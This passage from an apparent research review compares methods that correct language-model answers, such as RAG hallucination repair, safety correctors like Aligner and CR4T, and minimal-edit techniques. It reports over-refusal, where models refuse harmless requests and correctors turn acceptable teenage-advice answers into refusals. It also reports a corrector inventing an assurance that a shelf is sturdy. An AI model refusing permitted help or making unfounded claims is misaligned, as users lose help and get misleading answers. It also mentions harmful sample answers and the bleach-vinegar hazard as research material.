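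*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct support for showing a model where its errors are. Its detector can use a model's internal activations to highlight words that probably lack support. People found hallucinations in 71.1% of the original answers, 62.2% of those revised after a general warning, and 55.6% of those revised after the warning and the highlighted words. These percentages would fit a sample of 45 answers, in which case adding the highlights fixed three more answers than the warning alone.

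A model that is better at detecting errors isn't necessarily better at correcting them. In *FRED* (2025), which covers financial text among other material, a version of the small model Phi-4 detected errors better than OpenAI's o3, but o3 corrected them better.

### Correcting answers based on retrieved documents

Many assistants now retrieve documents and write answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, but errors still occur. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways to repair these errors on the same 916 answers, all of which a detector had flagged. The answers come from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked every unsupported passage.

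A program split the answers into 7,926 claims, and Qwen-2.5-32B estimated the probability that the source supported each one. Three methods were used to repair claims that scored below 50%. The first deleted the claim, the second replaced it with a sentence from the source, and the third had a smaller Qwen model rewrite it. If a replacement failed a check, for example because it contained a name or number missing from the source, the system fell back on a simpler method, with deletion as the last resort.

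One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while the other methods kept the prison term.

Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported. Some figures below are calculated from the differences the study reports.

| Repair | Text kept | Judged faulty by Qwen | By Llama | By Gemma |
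|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete the claim | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | about 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite the claim | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Restricting a corrector to one kind of operation, even deletion, doesn't ensure that its edits are small. Deleting whole claims removed over a third of the text here. CompEdit also only removes things, but it changed very little because it cuts names and figures out of sentences.

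Deletion leaves the fewest faulty answers and rewriting the most, according to every judge. This is partly expected, because shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The absolute figures are much less reliable than this ranking, since even before any repair, Qwen flagged 74% of the answers that people had marked as clean, and Gemma flagged 98%.

A larger problem for minimal editing is that the system changed so much correct text. Only 40% of the flagged claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations overlapped a passage that the annotators had marked. As a result, the system edited 84% of the clean answers, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text. Flagging only claims with less than a 10% chance of support would have raised the overlap rate to just 46%, and the system would have missed more real errors. Some edits may have removed mistakes that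 the annotators overlooked, but the study can't show how many.

In one answer, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a source sentence that described its menu as "scattered and overwhelming". This kept the answer's length but dropped the point about atmosphere. Nobody has yet asked readers which of the three repairs they prefer.

Companies already sell correctors of this kind. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes one that works on single sentences. When a detector finds a sentence that the customer's documents don't support, a language model compares the sentence with the documents. If they have nothing in common, the system may remove the sentence. Otherwise the model rewrites it to match the documents before the user sees the answer.

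Microsoft's product documentation, *Groundedness detection*, labels correction a preview, and each of its examples changes one detail, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066. It gives no figures for the typical size of an edit. One example also shows how a small edit can leave out relevant information. A customer asks for the current interest rate, and the draft says 5%. The source says "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%". The number now matches the source, but without the date, the customer can't tell that the rate may have changed.

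A competitor, Vectara, promises in *Hallucination correction* that its product makes "only the minimal changes needed" and explains each one. *HCMBench* describes the company's public test kit, which includes a corrector that never edits, as a baseline, and measures word overlap with the original to catch answers that drift. The results presented there for Vectara's own correctors cover factual accuracy but not overlap, so they don't show how well Vectara keeps its edits minimal.

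### When other sentences depend on the error

Most of these examples have one wrong detail that nothing else relies on. In a harder case from RARR's results on chains of reasoning, the question was whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five. The draft said that he has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand. RARR corrected the number to four but kept the conclusion that one hand is enough, so the answer now contradicts the corrected fact.

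The same difficulty arises in practical advice. Suppose an assistant tells a traveller:

> The clinic closes at 6 pm on Fridays. Your train arrives at 5.15 pm, so you can collect your prescription that evening. You don't need to arrange a delivery.

The clinic's website gives the closing time as 5 pm. Changing the 6 to a 5 fixes the only statement that the website contradicts, but the traveller would still go to a closed clinic. A minimal edit has to remove the whole fault, and here that takes three words:

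The clinic closes at 5 pm on Fridays. Your train arrives at 5.15 pm, so you cannot collect your prescription that evening. You will need to arrange a delivery.

Changing three of the 30 words makes the answer correct, although the last sentence is stiff and a rewrite would put the advice first. The second and third words are hard to find because no website shows whether this traveller can collect a prescription on Friday evening. A corrector that keeps whatever it can't check, as RARR tends to, would keep the bad advice. One that deletes every claim the source doesn't support might return only the first sentence, which is true but leaves the traveller to work out what to do.

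Facts about a single event can also depend on one another. A draft in Chen and colleagues' study said that James Marion Sims performed the first caesarean section in 1846, in the United States. PURR changed the date to 1610 and the country to the United Kingdom but kept Sims, so the edited sentence credits a nineteenth-century surgeon with an operation in 1610. Its attribution score still rose from 0 to 0.20.

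A second round of editing gives a corrector another chance to catch such conflicts. Lee and colleagues report that the factual quality of summaries improved by about 50% between the first round and the last. But their method works better on isolated errors than on errors that depend on each other, because the model compares each summary with the article and keeps no record of earlier changes. To repair the clinic advice reliably, a corrector would need to check the rest of the draft against both its own edit and the source.

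More rounds of editing can also make a summary worse. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Mixtral edited the wrong part of a summary and added a reference to a "brown threat" that was not in the article. In the next round it tried to correct this error and moved further off the subject. By the third round the summary was about Russian passports for Ukrainian citizens, and its factual score had fallen from 3.86 after the first edit to 1.53. The model then rated the summary as faithful and stopped.

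## What correcting unsafe answers costs in helpfulness

An unsafe answer can be accurate in every detail, so checking it against a source may not reveal the fault. To make it safe, a corrector has to remove something the user may well have wanted. Suppose someone asks how to get mould off a bathroom wall, and the draft suggests bleach, an open window and, for stubborn patches, bleach mixed with vinegar. That mixture gives off chlorine gas, so the best correction drops the suggestion, warns against mixing the two and leaves the other advice alone.

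A clumsier corrector might delete everything about bleach, including the part that works. It might keep the advice but add so many general warnings about chemicals that the user stops reading. Or it might replace the answer with a refusal, which is safe but doesn't help the user remove the mould.

Correction can also make an answer more helpful. Upstream models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones, and a corrector can replace the refusal with an answer. A few large gains like this can hide many small losses in an average, so it matters which answers improved.

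### How Aligner learns what to change

Several later safety correctors take Aligner as their starting point. Ji and colleagues trained it on examples with three parts: a question x, an original answer yₒ and a corrected answer y꜀. Training minimises

−E[log μ(y꜀ | yₒ, x)]

where μ is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer after seeing the question and the original, and E is the average over all the examples. In words, the corrector learns to make the reference correction as likely as possible.

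As in Welleck and colleagues' formula, the whole system's probability of producing y꜀ is a sum over all possible drafts, so it can't be smaller than this one draft's share:

p(y꜀ | x) ≥ μ(y꜀ | yₒ, x) · π(yₒ | x)

Here π is the upstream model, which stays fixed during training. Raising μ therefore raises the minimum probability that the whole system gives a good answer.

The training objective has no term for safety, helpfulness or edit distance, so the corrector learns how much to change from the corrected answers in its training data. Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 queries and about 57,000 answers from open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to be more helpful, harmless and honest, and kept any original that already met these principles.

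People wrote about 27% of the corrections, in two stages. They first wrote a harmless answer, then a final version that took account of both the original and the harmless answer. In the second stage, they could restore useful content that the first had removed.

The resulting corrector changes some answers much more than others. When one user asked how to traumatise someone physically without getting arrested, Alpaca-7B listed slapping, biting and kicking. The corrector replaced the whole list with advice to talk openly with the person. When another user called Black Lives Matter activists criminals, Llama2-70B-Chat refused to answer but then explained what the movement wants. The corrector removed the refusal and kept much of the explanation.

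### What Aligner's percentages mean

The paper's abstract gives the 7-billion-parameter corrector an average improvement of 68.9% in helpfulness and 23.8% in harmlessness. These are net win rates, which come from judges comparing each corrected answer with the original:

net win rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

If judges prefer the correction 50 times and the original 30 times, with 20 ties, the net win rate is 20%. This rate counts a tiny win the same as a serious loss, so it doesn't mean the answers became 20% more helpful.

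The 68.9% is the average of two tests that have little to do with safety: replying to emotional messages (82.5%) and summarising dialogues (55.2%). On BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two collections of harmful questions, helpfulness rose by an average of 21.9%. The 23.8% for harmlessness comes from the same collections, so the comparable figure for helpfulness is 21.9%.

Results vary widely around that average from one upstream model to another. The table shows net win rates for the 7B corrector with six of the eleven upstream models. Ji and colleagues don't state which size of corrector produced the changes in length.

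| Upstream model | Change in answer length | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: harmless | HarmfulQA: helpful | HarmfulQA: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | +239% | 58.4% | 30.3% | 69.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4 | +61% | 18.6% | 25.8% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | −1% | 34.9% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 70.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | −6% | 51.0% | 55.9% | −1.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | −25% | 19.9% | 7.4% | −5.7% | 22.1% |
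| Llama2-70B-Chat | −26% | 5.2% | 2.4% | −6.6% | 4.1% |

Claude 2 gained the most helpfulness, and its answers were by far the shortest before correction. Ji and colleagues observe that GPT-4 often refused to answer and that the corrector improved these refusals by adding information. Added information may also explain much of Claude 2's gain. Llama2-70B-Chat was already safe, so the corrector had little harm to remove and may have removed useful content instead.

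The three losses on HarmfulQA are small, though. With 700 questions, chance could shift a net win rate by up to about 7 points. The 2B and 13B correctors also raised Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness on the same questions, by 21.3% and 6.3%, so the losses don't follow a clear pattern.

A model judge may score answers higher just for being longer. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a related bias in a judge that, before training, scored text that seemed complete above text that fitted its context. Length can't explain all of Aligner's gains, because Alpaca's answers became more helpful without getting longer. Human judges also agreed closely with GPT-4 about the 2B corrector's results.

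Ji and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore safety when it judged helpfulness, so effective instructions for a crime should count as helpful and removing them should count as a loss. Alpaca's helpfulness gains after correction suggest either that its harmful answers were of little use even to someone with bad intentions, or that GPT-4 didn't fully separate helpfulness from safety.

A high win rate can also include bad corrections. One user had built a shelf from odd parts, and Llama2-70B-Chat congratulated them and offered to help with any concerns about its stability. The 13B corrector copied the first three sentences, then wrote an assurance that the shelf would be "sturdy and functional". The new version is warmer, but the corrector had no evidence that the shelf was safe. The paper includes this example from the emotional messages, where the same pair of models had a net win rate of 94.6%.

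### Safer answers with and without the loss

Ji and colleagues also asked upstream models to criticise and revise their own answers instead of using a corrector. Self-critique improved GPT-4's helpfulness more than the 7B corrector did (26.6% against 17.5%) but improved its harmlessness less (15.3% against 26.9%). With prompts from Constitutional AI, Llama2-13B-Chat gained 27.4% in harmlessness and lost 0.5% in helpfulness, while with the corrector it gained 19.5% in harmlessness and 17.8% in helpfulness. The methods balanced helpfulness and harmlessness differently, and none was best for every model.

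The clearest evidence that making answers safer can make them much less helpful comes from an experiment in which Ji and colleagues trained upstream models on the corrected answers. When Alpaca-7B learned to imitate these answers, it gained 63.7% in harmlessness and 14.0% in helpfulness. When it learned by reinforcement to prefer them to the originals, it gained almost as much harmlessness (62.6%) but lost 38.9% in helpfulness, a difference that measuring harmlessness alone would miss. Ji and colleagues attribute such losses to cautious answers that contain little information.

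Aligner's results date from 2024, and companies have since replaced the models it corrected. OpenAI has also changed its training so that models answer risky questions with as much safe help as possible instead of refusing outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that this made answers more helpful with no loss of safety. A corrector behind such a model would have fewer needless refusals to fix, so it would probably improve helpfulness less than Aligner did with Claude 2.

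The helpfulness scores in that study cover only answers that graders judged safe, whereas Ji and colleagues' judges scored every answer and ignored safety, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Scoring only safe answers can also lower a corrector's score when it improves an answer. If it makes a difficult answer safe but not very useful, that answer now counts toward the average and pulls it down, even though the user is better off.

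### Correcting one sentence at a time

A user of Aligner has to wait until the upstream model has finished its answer. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) criticises this delay, and also warns that the corrector may cope badly with answers unlike those in its training data. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, shorten the wait by correcting each sentence as it appears:

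1. The upstream model writes one sentence.
2. The corrector copies the sentence if it is good and rewrites it if it isn't.
3. The upstream model reads the corrected sentence as if it had written it, and continues from there.

In tests of sentence-by-sentence correction, users of Aligner waited ten times as long for the first word. Correcting each sentence as it is written also lets a small corrector steer a larger model, since one corrected sentence can change the rest of the answer. But the size of an edit is then hard to define. If the corrector changes the second sentence, the upstream model may write a different third sentence, and there is no finished draft to compare it with.

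Lou and colleagues had stronger models prepare the training data, with the instruction "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good." They then paired a 2B corrector with Llama2-70B-Chat and compared the results with the answers Llama wrote alone. The maximum gains given in the abstract are 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, both from round 7, where a round is one cycle of writing and correcting a sentence.

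| Round | Helpful (net win rate) | Harmless (net win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | −30.6% |
| 2 | 70.9% | −32.7% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 73.4% | −23.1% |
| 6 | 51.0% | −12.0% |
| 7 | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 22.2% |

In six of the seven rounds before round 7, the corrected answers were more harmful than Llama's own. Helpfulness peaked at round 3 and then fell, which Lou and colleagues attribute to answers becoming too long. Stopping at round 2 would have made the answers much more helpful but less safe, while continuing to round 10 would have kept the safety but lost most of the helpfulness.

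The harmlessness figures fluctuate too much to support a precise conclusion. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is unstable. Each of the eleven figures could have come from fewer than 50 comparisons (36.0%, for example, is 9 out of 25), although the test set has 700 questions.

The comparison with the original Aligner is also doubtful. Lou and colleagues give it 21.3% for helpfulness and 7.2% for harmlessness. These figures match Ji and colleagues' published results for their 2B corrector on HarmfulQA, but Stream Aligner's test questions come from a different collection.

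### Rewriting refusals for adolescents

*CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a refusal as a fault in its own right. Its system revises a model's answers to teenagers, who may be asking about self-harm or drugs and may have nobody else to ask. A classifier first assigns the question to one of five subjects. The upstream model then answers, and detectors check whether the answer is unsafe or amounts to a refusal. If it is neither, the user gets it unchanged.

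Otherwise, a model rewrites the answer using that subject's rules on what to remove and what to add. For drugs and alcohol, it removes advice on obtaining or hiding them and adds health information without scolding the user. It is also instructed to keep the useful content of the original.

An and colleagues ran 513 questions, mostly from two collections of child-safety tests, through four upstream models. The detectors flagged 262 of the 2,052 answers. Only 25 of these were unsafe, and the other 237 were refusals. Rewriting turned 177 of the 262 (68%) into safe answers that were not refusals.

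They also tried rewriting every answer, whether or not the detectors had flagged it. The last two columns show how often each model's answers were refusals before and after.

| Upstream model | Flagged | Fixed by targeted rewriting | Refusals before | Refusals after rewriting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 95 | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 46 | 9.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 31 | 17.4% | 24.8% |
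| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 5 | 0.4% | 6.0% |

For Llama, rewriting every answer produced 127 new refusals. The detectors had flagged only 91 of its answers, so at least 36 of these refusals replaced acceptable answers. The same calculation gives at least 25 for GPT-OSS. Each of these unnecessary edits directly reduced helpfulness.

An and colleagues found that, across all four models combined, targeted rewriting left 0.4% of answers unsafe and 3.8% as refusals, compared with 0.7% and 9.1% when the system rewrote everything. Before rewriting, the rates were 1.2% and 11.7%. Targeted rewriting did better on both measures, but unsafe answers were so rare that the difference in safety was only seven answers.

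GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 rated the flagged answers from 1 to 5 before and after rewriting. The average score for useful information rose from 3.54 to 3.93, and the average for reducing risk rose from 4.47 to 4.72. The largest gain in information, from 3.31 to 3.95, was on self-harm and mental health. The starting score of 3.54 is high for a group made up mostly of refusals, so many of the original answers probably contained some useful advice. The two judges agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.62.

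An and colleagues also report that the information score didn't fall significantly for the 1,790 answers the detectors had passed, as expected if the system delivers those answers unchanged. They haven't tested the system with real teenagers, and their figures don't include how much of each answer the rewriter changed. The results are good evidence for replacing needless refusals but provide little evidence about repairing dangerous answers.

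### Correctors with no measure of what they lose

Other recent safety correctors provide even less evidence about helpfulness. Campbell and colleagues route each draft to a corrector for one kind of harm. They had model judges decide only whether the correction was less harmful than the draft, and they acknowledge that this may not show whether the answer is still relevant to the question.

Their training data makes such a loss more likely. For BeaverTails, they paired every unsafe answer with every safe answer to the same question and used the safe one as the correction. The safe answer is usually a separate text, so these pairs do little to train the corrector to keep any of the draft. Aligner's annotators at least started from the answer they were correcting.

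In *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models*, Njeh, Nakouri and Jaafar (2025) trained a small corrector on similar pairs of rejected and preferred answers. The corrector runs only when a draft scores above a threshold for toxicity or for resemblance to known attacks. With GPT-4 as the upstream model, the average toxicity score fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

Njeh and colleagues checked whether correction changes meaning, but on unrelated sentences. They took pairs of sentences, some with the same meaning, and ran both sentences through the corrector. A classifier's accuracy at telling which pairs matched fell only from 56.8% to 56.1%. The classifier was already barely better than guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The test also compares the two corrected sentences with each other, not with the originals, so a corrector that damaged both in the same way could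 pass.

In one of their examples, they count a request for reasons why Tylenol can be poisonous as toxic, because someone could misuse the answer. Correcting that answer could remove information a parent would need when deciding where to keep the medicine.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of edit size. A detector picks out the words most responsible for a text's harm, and a model replaces them under one of five limits on how many tokens it may change. With the best detector, 38% of texts became safe under the tightest limit and 61% under the loosest. With the other detectors, 11% to 21% became safe under the tightest limit and 41% to 53% under the loosest. Larger edits made more texts safe, but the gains shrank each time the limit was loosened, and many texts stayed unsafe even under the loosest limit.

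Results also varied widely between collections. With one detector, 96% of texts from one collection became safe under the loosest limit, compared with 14% from another. These figures show how many texts small edits fail to repair, but not how useful the repaired texts were, which an operator would need to know before allowing larger edits.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies appears to have measured edit size, safety and helpfulness for both minimal edits and free rewrites of the same unsafe answers. Bei and colleagues scored safety, preservation and helpfulness on the same rewrites, but their system edits in only one way. The main disagreement about safety correctors is therefore still open, although the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

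Shi and Li compared local edits with whole-answer rewrites on questions about past conversations, keeping the evidence the same. Local edits scored higher on one measure and rewrites on the other, both by less than one point. A similar comparison could be run on unsafe answers, where the difference could be much larger because the purpose of the whole answer may be unsafe.

A safety version would start with unsafe drafts from several current models. Before any correction, people would mark the harmful parts of each draft and list its legitimate information. One corrector would then revise every draft twice, once by quoting and replacing specific strings and once by writing a new answer, with the same description of the fault and the same number of attempts each time. A plain refusal would serve as a baseline, and a separate set of needless refusals would be used to measure how much helpfulness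 each method can add.

Judges not involved in triggering or training the corrector would decide whether each answer was safe. Other judges would measure how much of the listed information remained and rate how well the answer served a user with a legitimate purpose. The researchers would also record edit distance, length and the number of added warnings to distinguish useful additions from padding.

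They would also have to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. One simple score is

(share made safe) × (share of useful content kept) − λ × (share left unsafe)

where λ is the harm of one unsafe answer relative to the benefit of one fully useful answer. Suppose patches make 70% of drafts safe and keep 90% of the useful content in those drafts, while rewrites make 90% safe and keep 60%. Patches then score 0.63 − 0.3λ and rewrites score 0.54 − 0.1λ. Patching is better if λ is below 0.45, and rewriting is better above that. A refusal scores 0, so it becomes the best choice once λ exceeds 5.4. For instructions that could help someone build a weapon, λ could easily be that high, whereas for a rude remark it might be close to zero.

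The researchers should report results for each kind of fault separately. Patches might do better on answers with a single slur, and rewrites might do better on answers that are dangerous throughout. A combined average could then make the two methods look equal. To measure a net win rate to within 5 points, the researchers would need about 1,500 drafts with each kind of fault.

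## How a corrector can be taught to leave good text alone

When An and colleagues rewrote every answer that Llama 3.1 8B gave to teenagers' questions, at least 36 acceptable answers became refusals. A detector that chooses which answers to rewrite prevents some of this damage, but only when it classifies the answers correctly. Developers can also make the corrector itself less likely to change good text by choosing different training examples, restricting the form of its output, discarding doubtful edits or changing its instructions.

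Almost all of these methods also make the corrector miss real faults. Most of the evidence comes from grammar correction, where annotators have marked the errors, so a program can count both needless edits and missed errors.

### Training on text that needs no change

A corrector trained only on faulty drafts has no examples of leaving a draft alone. Ji and colleagues give Aligner such examples in a warm-up stage, where the input is a question with an answer and the target is the same answer, so the model learns to copy. They then train it on real corrections. The idea comes from residual networks, an image-recognition design in which each block of layers passes its input along and learns only what to add to it.

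The Aligner paper compared warm-ups that used 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data. The warm-up improved Aligner's final performance on two collections of harmful questions, and the paper puts the best amount at somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 examples, which is a wide range for a training set of about 50,000. The comparison is also a strange test of a copying stage, because it doesn't show how often the corrector left a good answer unchanged.

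Better evidence comes from subjects that Aligner's training hardly covered. The 7-billion-parameter corrector raised GPT-4's scores by 1.9% on programming, 0.7% on general knowledge and 0.1% on mathematics. A model of that size would almost certainly have lowered the mathematics score if it had solved the problems from scratch. Ji and colleagues think Aligner avoided this by copying GPT-4's answer when a question was unfamiliar. It did lower GPT-4's score on a test of common misconceptions by 1.2%.

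Researchers in grammar correction used to remove error-free sentences from their training data. Their models learned the task from scratch and made too few corrections, so the researchers wanted to show them more errors. Large language models edit too much, so Staruch and colleagues tested whether the old practice still helped. They trained Gemma 2 9B on three versions of the same learners' essays. The first had only sentences with errors, the second had the original mixture, and the third also included every corrected sentence as a new input that needs no change. For example, the third version pairs "Alice have a cat" with the target "Alice has a cat", and also pairs "Alice has a cat" with itself.

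| Training data | Sentences with errors | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 60.7% | 58.8% | 0.603 |
| Original mixture | about 67% | 69.0% | 57.1% | 0.662 |
| Mixture plus copied corrections | about 40% | 71.4% | 53.4% | 0.669 |

On the BEA-2019 development set, keeping the error-free sentences raised precision by eight points and lowered recall by less than two. Adding the copied corrections raised precision much less and lowered recall more. Keeping the error-free sentences even helped slightly on JFLEG, where the references are fluent rewrites.

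Staruch and colleagues then found a way to control the trade-off more finely. They split the last stage of training in two, showing the model all the sentences with errors first and then the error-free ones. In the second part every target is identical to its input, so the model learns only when to stop editing. How strongly the model learns this depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the model's weights.

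With a learning rate of 0.0000001 in this part of training, precision was 65% and recall 58%. Tripling the rate raised precision to 74% and lowered recall to 50%, which was close to the best F0.5 found. At five times the original rate, precision rose to 79%, but recall fell to 32%. Anyone who uses the method has to find the right rate again for each new model or dataset, and a small mistake produces a corrector that ignores most errors. With the right setting, Gemma 2 27B reached 0.787 on the BEA-2019 test, the best score for a single fine-tuned model.

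All of this training treats a sentence as one example, though a model may make a good edit and a needless one in the same sentence. Edit-wise preference optimisation, which Jiehao Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, assigns rewards to individual edits, according to Goto and colleagues. The edit penalty that Zhu and colleagues used for programs, by contrast, applies to the whole repair. Neither approach is clearly better in a comparison by Staruch and colleagues. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters trained with edit-wise preference optimisation scored 0.759 on BEA-2019, below Staruch and colleagues' two best models but above their other two. On CoNLL-2014 it scored 0.703, while their best result was 0.694.

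### Steering Aligner between copying and correcting

Ji and colleagues also looked inside Aligner for the decision about how much to change. They used a 7-billion-parameter corrector built on Llama 2, and the experiment had three steps:

1. They gave the corrector a question and an answer, followed by the opening words of either the original answer or the corrected one. In each case they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer.
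2. They subtracted the activations for copying from those for correcting, and used principal component analysis to find the single direction that best captured the difference.
3. They added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the corrector wrote new answers, and measured how far each new answer was from the original.

If h stands for the corrector's activations, v for the direction and α for the multiple, the change is simply

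h′ = h + α · v

The size of a correction here is the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the original answer. Aligner copied the original at one end of the range of α and changed far more than it normally would at the other. In between, the average size of the correction rose almost linearly with α (R² was about 0.93). Scans of only two examples also suggest that the early layers determine how much to correct and the later layers make the correction.

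This is useful for an operator, who could make the same corrector cautious with contracts and freer with casual chat without retraining it. However, the experiment measured only how much text changed, and Ji and colleagues don't report how safe the answers were at each setting. Pushing Aligner towards copying would presumably preserve dangerous answers as well as good ones, since the setting doesn't make the corrector any better at telling which ones need editing.

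### Formats that allow only small replacements

The editor in Shi and Li's MemMend has to answer KEEP or propose up to three exact replacements. Under simple rules, it sees only answers that say the information is missing, answers longer than 20 words, and answers to questions that ask for a list. An answer of just "No" always stays unchanged. Some kinds of correction also have a word limit. A correction to who said something may add at most four new words, and one that makes a date more precise may add at most eight.

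Shi and Li tested the system on 451 questions about records of earlier tasks on websites and in business software. GPT-5.6-Sol both wrote and revised the answers.

| Revision | Correct answers | Calls to the reviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183 | 0 |
| Replacements only, selected answers | 186 | 57 |
| Replacements only, all answers | 185 | 451 |
| Whole-answer rewriting, selected answers | 184 | 58 |
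| General revision, all answers | 152 | 451 |

General revision repaired three answers and spoiled 34. An editor that saw every answer but could only replace strings avoided nearly all of that damage and did no harm overall. So did an editor that rewrote whole answers but saw only the selected ones. The replacement format also came with stricter instructions about what to repair, so the format alone may not explain the improvement.

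The system repaired only three of the 268 wrong answers, but general revision, which could rewrite freely, also repaired only three, so caution does not appear to have reduced the number of repairs. In 13 cases the system had retrieved no evidence, so no editing policy could have helped.

The drawback is easier to see on a set of 200 questions about the lives of invented characters. GPT-5.2 scored the answers for completeness, and MemMend's averaged 22.0 out of 100, compared with 30.5 after three rounds of free revision. Free revision also scored higher overall, at 51.5 against 46.8. An answer that omits facts from several records may need reorganising, and Shi and Li acknowledge that exact replacements can be too rigid for this.

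### Discarding doubtful edits

An operator can also let the corrector propose edits freely and then accept only some of them. In *Causal Edit Serialization*, Robinson (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to write corrections as commands, such as "replace" or "delete", that point to positions in the draft. The operator can set how confident the model must be before it starts an edit, and can reject a finished edit that looks risky.

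Robinson's filter accepted a correction only if it changed just one place in the sentence and removed and inserted at most four characters in total. The model's average log probability for its editing decisions also had to be at least −0.6, or about 55% per decision. The test used 5,000 sentences that needed correcting and their corrected versions, which needed no changes. GPT-5 Mini judged the changes to the faulty sentences.

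| Policy | Faulty sentences changed | Improved | Made worse | Correct sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every edit | 1,137 | 619 | 382 | 3.5% |
| Threshold and filter | 880 | 601 | 138 | 1.5% |

The stricter policy removed almost two thirds of the harmful changes and hardly any of the useful ones. With a lower threshold, the model changed 60% of the faulty sentences and worsened more of them than it improved.

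The filter seems to have little downside partly because the model was already a weak corrector. Under the strict policy it left 82% of the faulty sentences unchanged, and under either policy it improved about one in eight. The comparison is also approximate, because GPT-5 Mini scored the two policies in separate runs and had produced some of the edits the model trained on.

Limiting edits to four characters suits corrections to spelling and word endings. The limit would allow a change from 1899 to 1889, but it would block a change from "break" to "continue" or the removal of a suggestion to mix bleach with vinegar.

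Goto and colleagues generate eight corrections of the same sentence and keep an edit only if enough of them agree on it, instead of relying on confidence. One learner wrote "when the semester start" in a sentence that ended with "travelling". In a single attempt, Llama 3.1 8B corrected "start", changed "travelling" to the American spelling, and added unrelated text about a new employee. Requiring two votes removed the unrelated text. Requiring four still left the American spelling, and requiring seven left only the correction to "starts".

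Voting therefore easily removes needless changes that the model makes only occasionally, but those it makes habitually can remain until the threshold is high. A threshold that high also removes some good edits that the model makes only occasionally.

The method helps most when a text has few errors. On CWEB-G, the English test set with the fewest errors, voting raised Gemma 2 9B's precision from 29% to 41% but lowered its recall from 64% to 52%. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's precision from 20% to 38% but lowered its recall from 62% to 33%. On German learners' essays, which need almost three word changes per sentence, Gemma 3 12B lost 14 points of recall and gained almost no precision. A strong upstream model's drafts probably resemble CWEB-G more than the German essays.

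I doubt voting on exact edits would work for safety. Grammatical errors usually have one or two obvious corrections, so the same edit turns up repeatedly. But a corrector that adds a warning about chlorine gas might phrase it eight different ways, so no version would get more than one vote.

In translation, Deoghare and colleagues protect good words while the corrector generates its output. A separate model labels each word of the machine translation as OK or BAD, and the search for the best correction considers only versions that contain every unbroken run of OK words. The table gives the translation edit rate against a human correction, where lower is better.

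| Method | English–German | English–Hindi | English–Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the translation alone | 19.06 | 47.43 | 22.93 |
| Ordinary post-editor | 18.91 | 21.48 | 19.39 |
| Post-editor with protected phrases | 18.26 | 19.62 | 17.95 |
| The same, with perfect labels | 17.74 | 19.43 | 17.31 |

The German translations were already good, and the ordinary post-editor barely improved them. Protecting phrases made the improvement about five times as large. However, the post-editor must keep a wrong word that is labelled OK, even if it would otherwise have corrected it. The last row shows how much the labelling model's mistakes reduce the improvement. The method also guarantees only that a protected phrase appears somewhere in the output, so the post-editor could still write a new sentence that uses the same phrases to say something different.

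### Asking for minimal edits

Someone who uses a commercial model through an API may be able to change only the prompt. Karpo and Chernodub started with a plain request to fix grammar and spelling, then told the models to make minimal, precise edits and not to paraphrase. They also tried adding eight worked examples and a list of the 25 error types that the scoring program recognises. These are the results for two of their seven models on the BEA-2019 development set.

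| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | 45.3% | 46.9% | 0.456 |
| Qwen3-8B | Minimal edits | 56.4% | 27.6% | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-8B | Minimal edits, examples | 58.1% | 30.1% | 0.490 |
| Qwen3-8B | Minimal edits, examples, error types | 57.8% | 29.7% | 0.486 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 57.6% | 51.1% | 0.562 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal edits | 70.2% | 30.7% | 0.558 |
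| Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal edits, examples | 66.1% | 40.6% | 0.588 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal edits, examples, error types | 66.5% | 41.3% | 0.593 |

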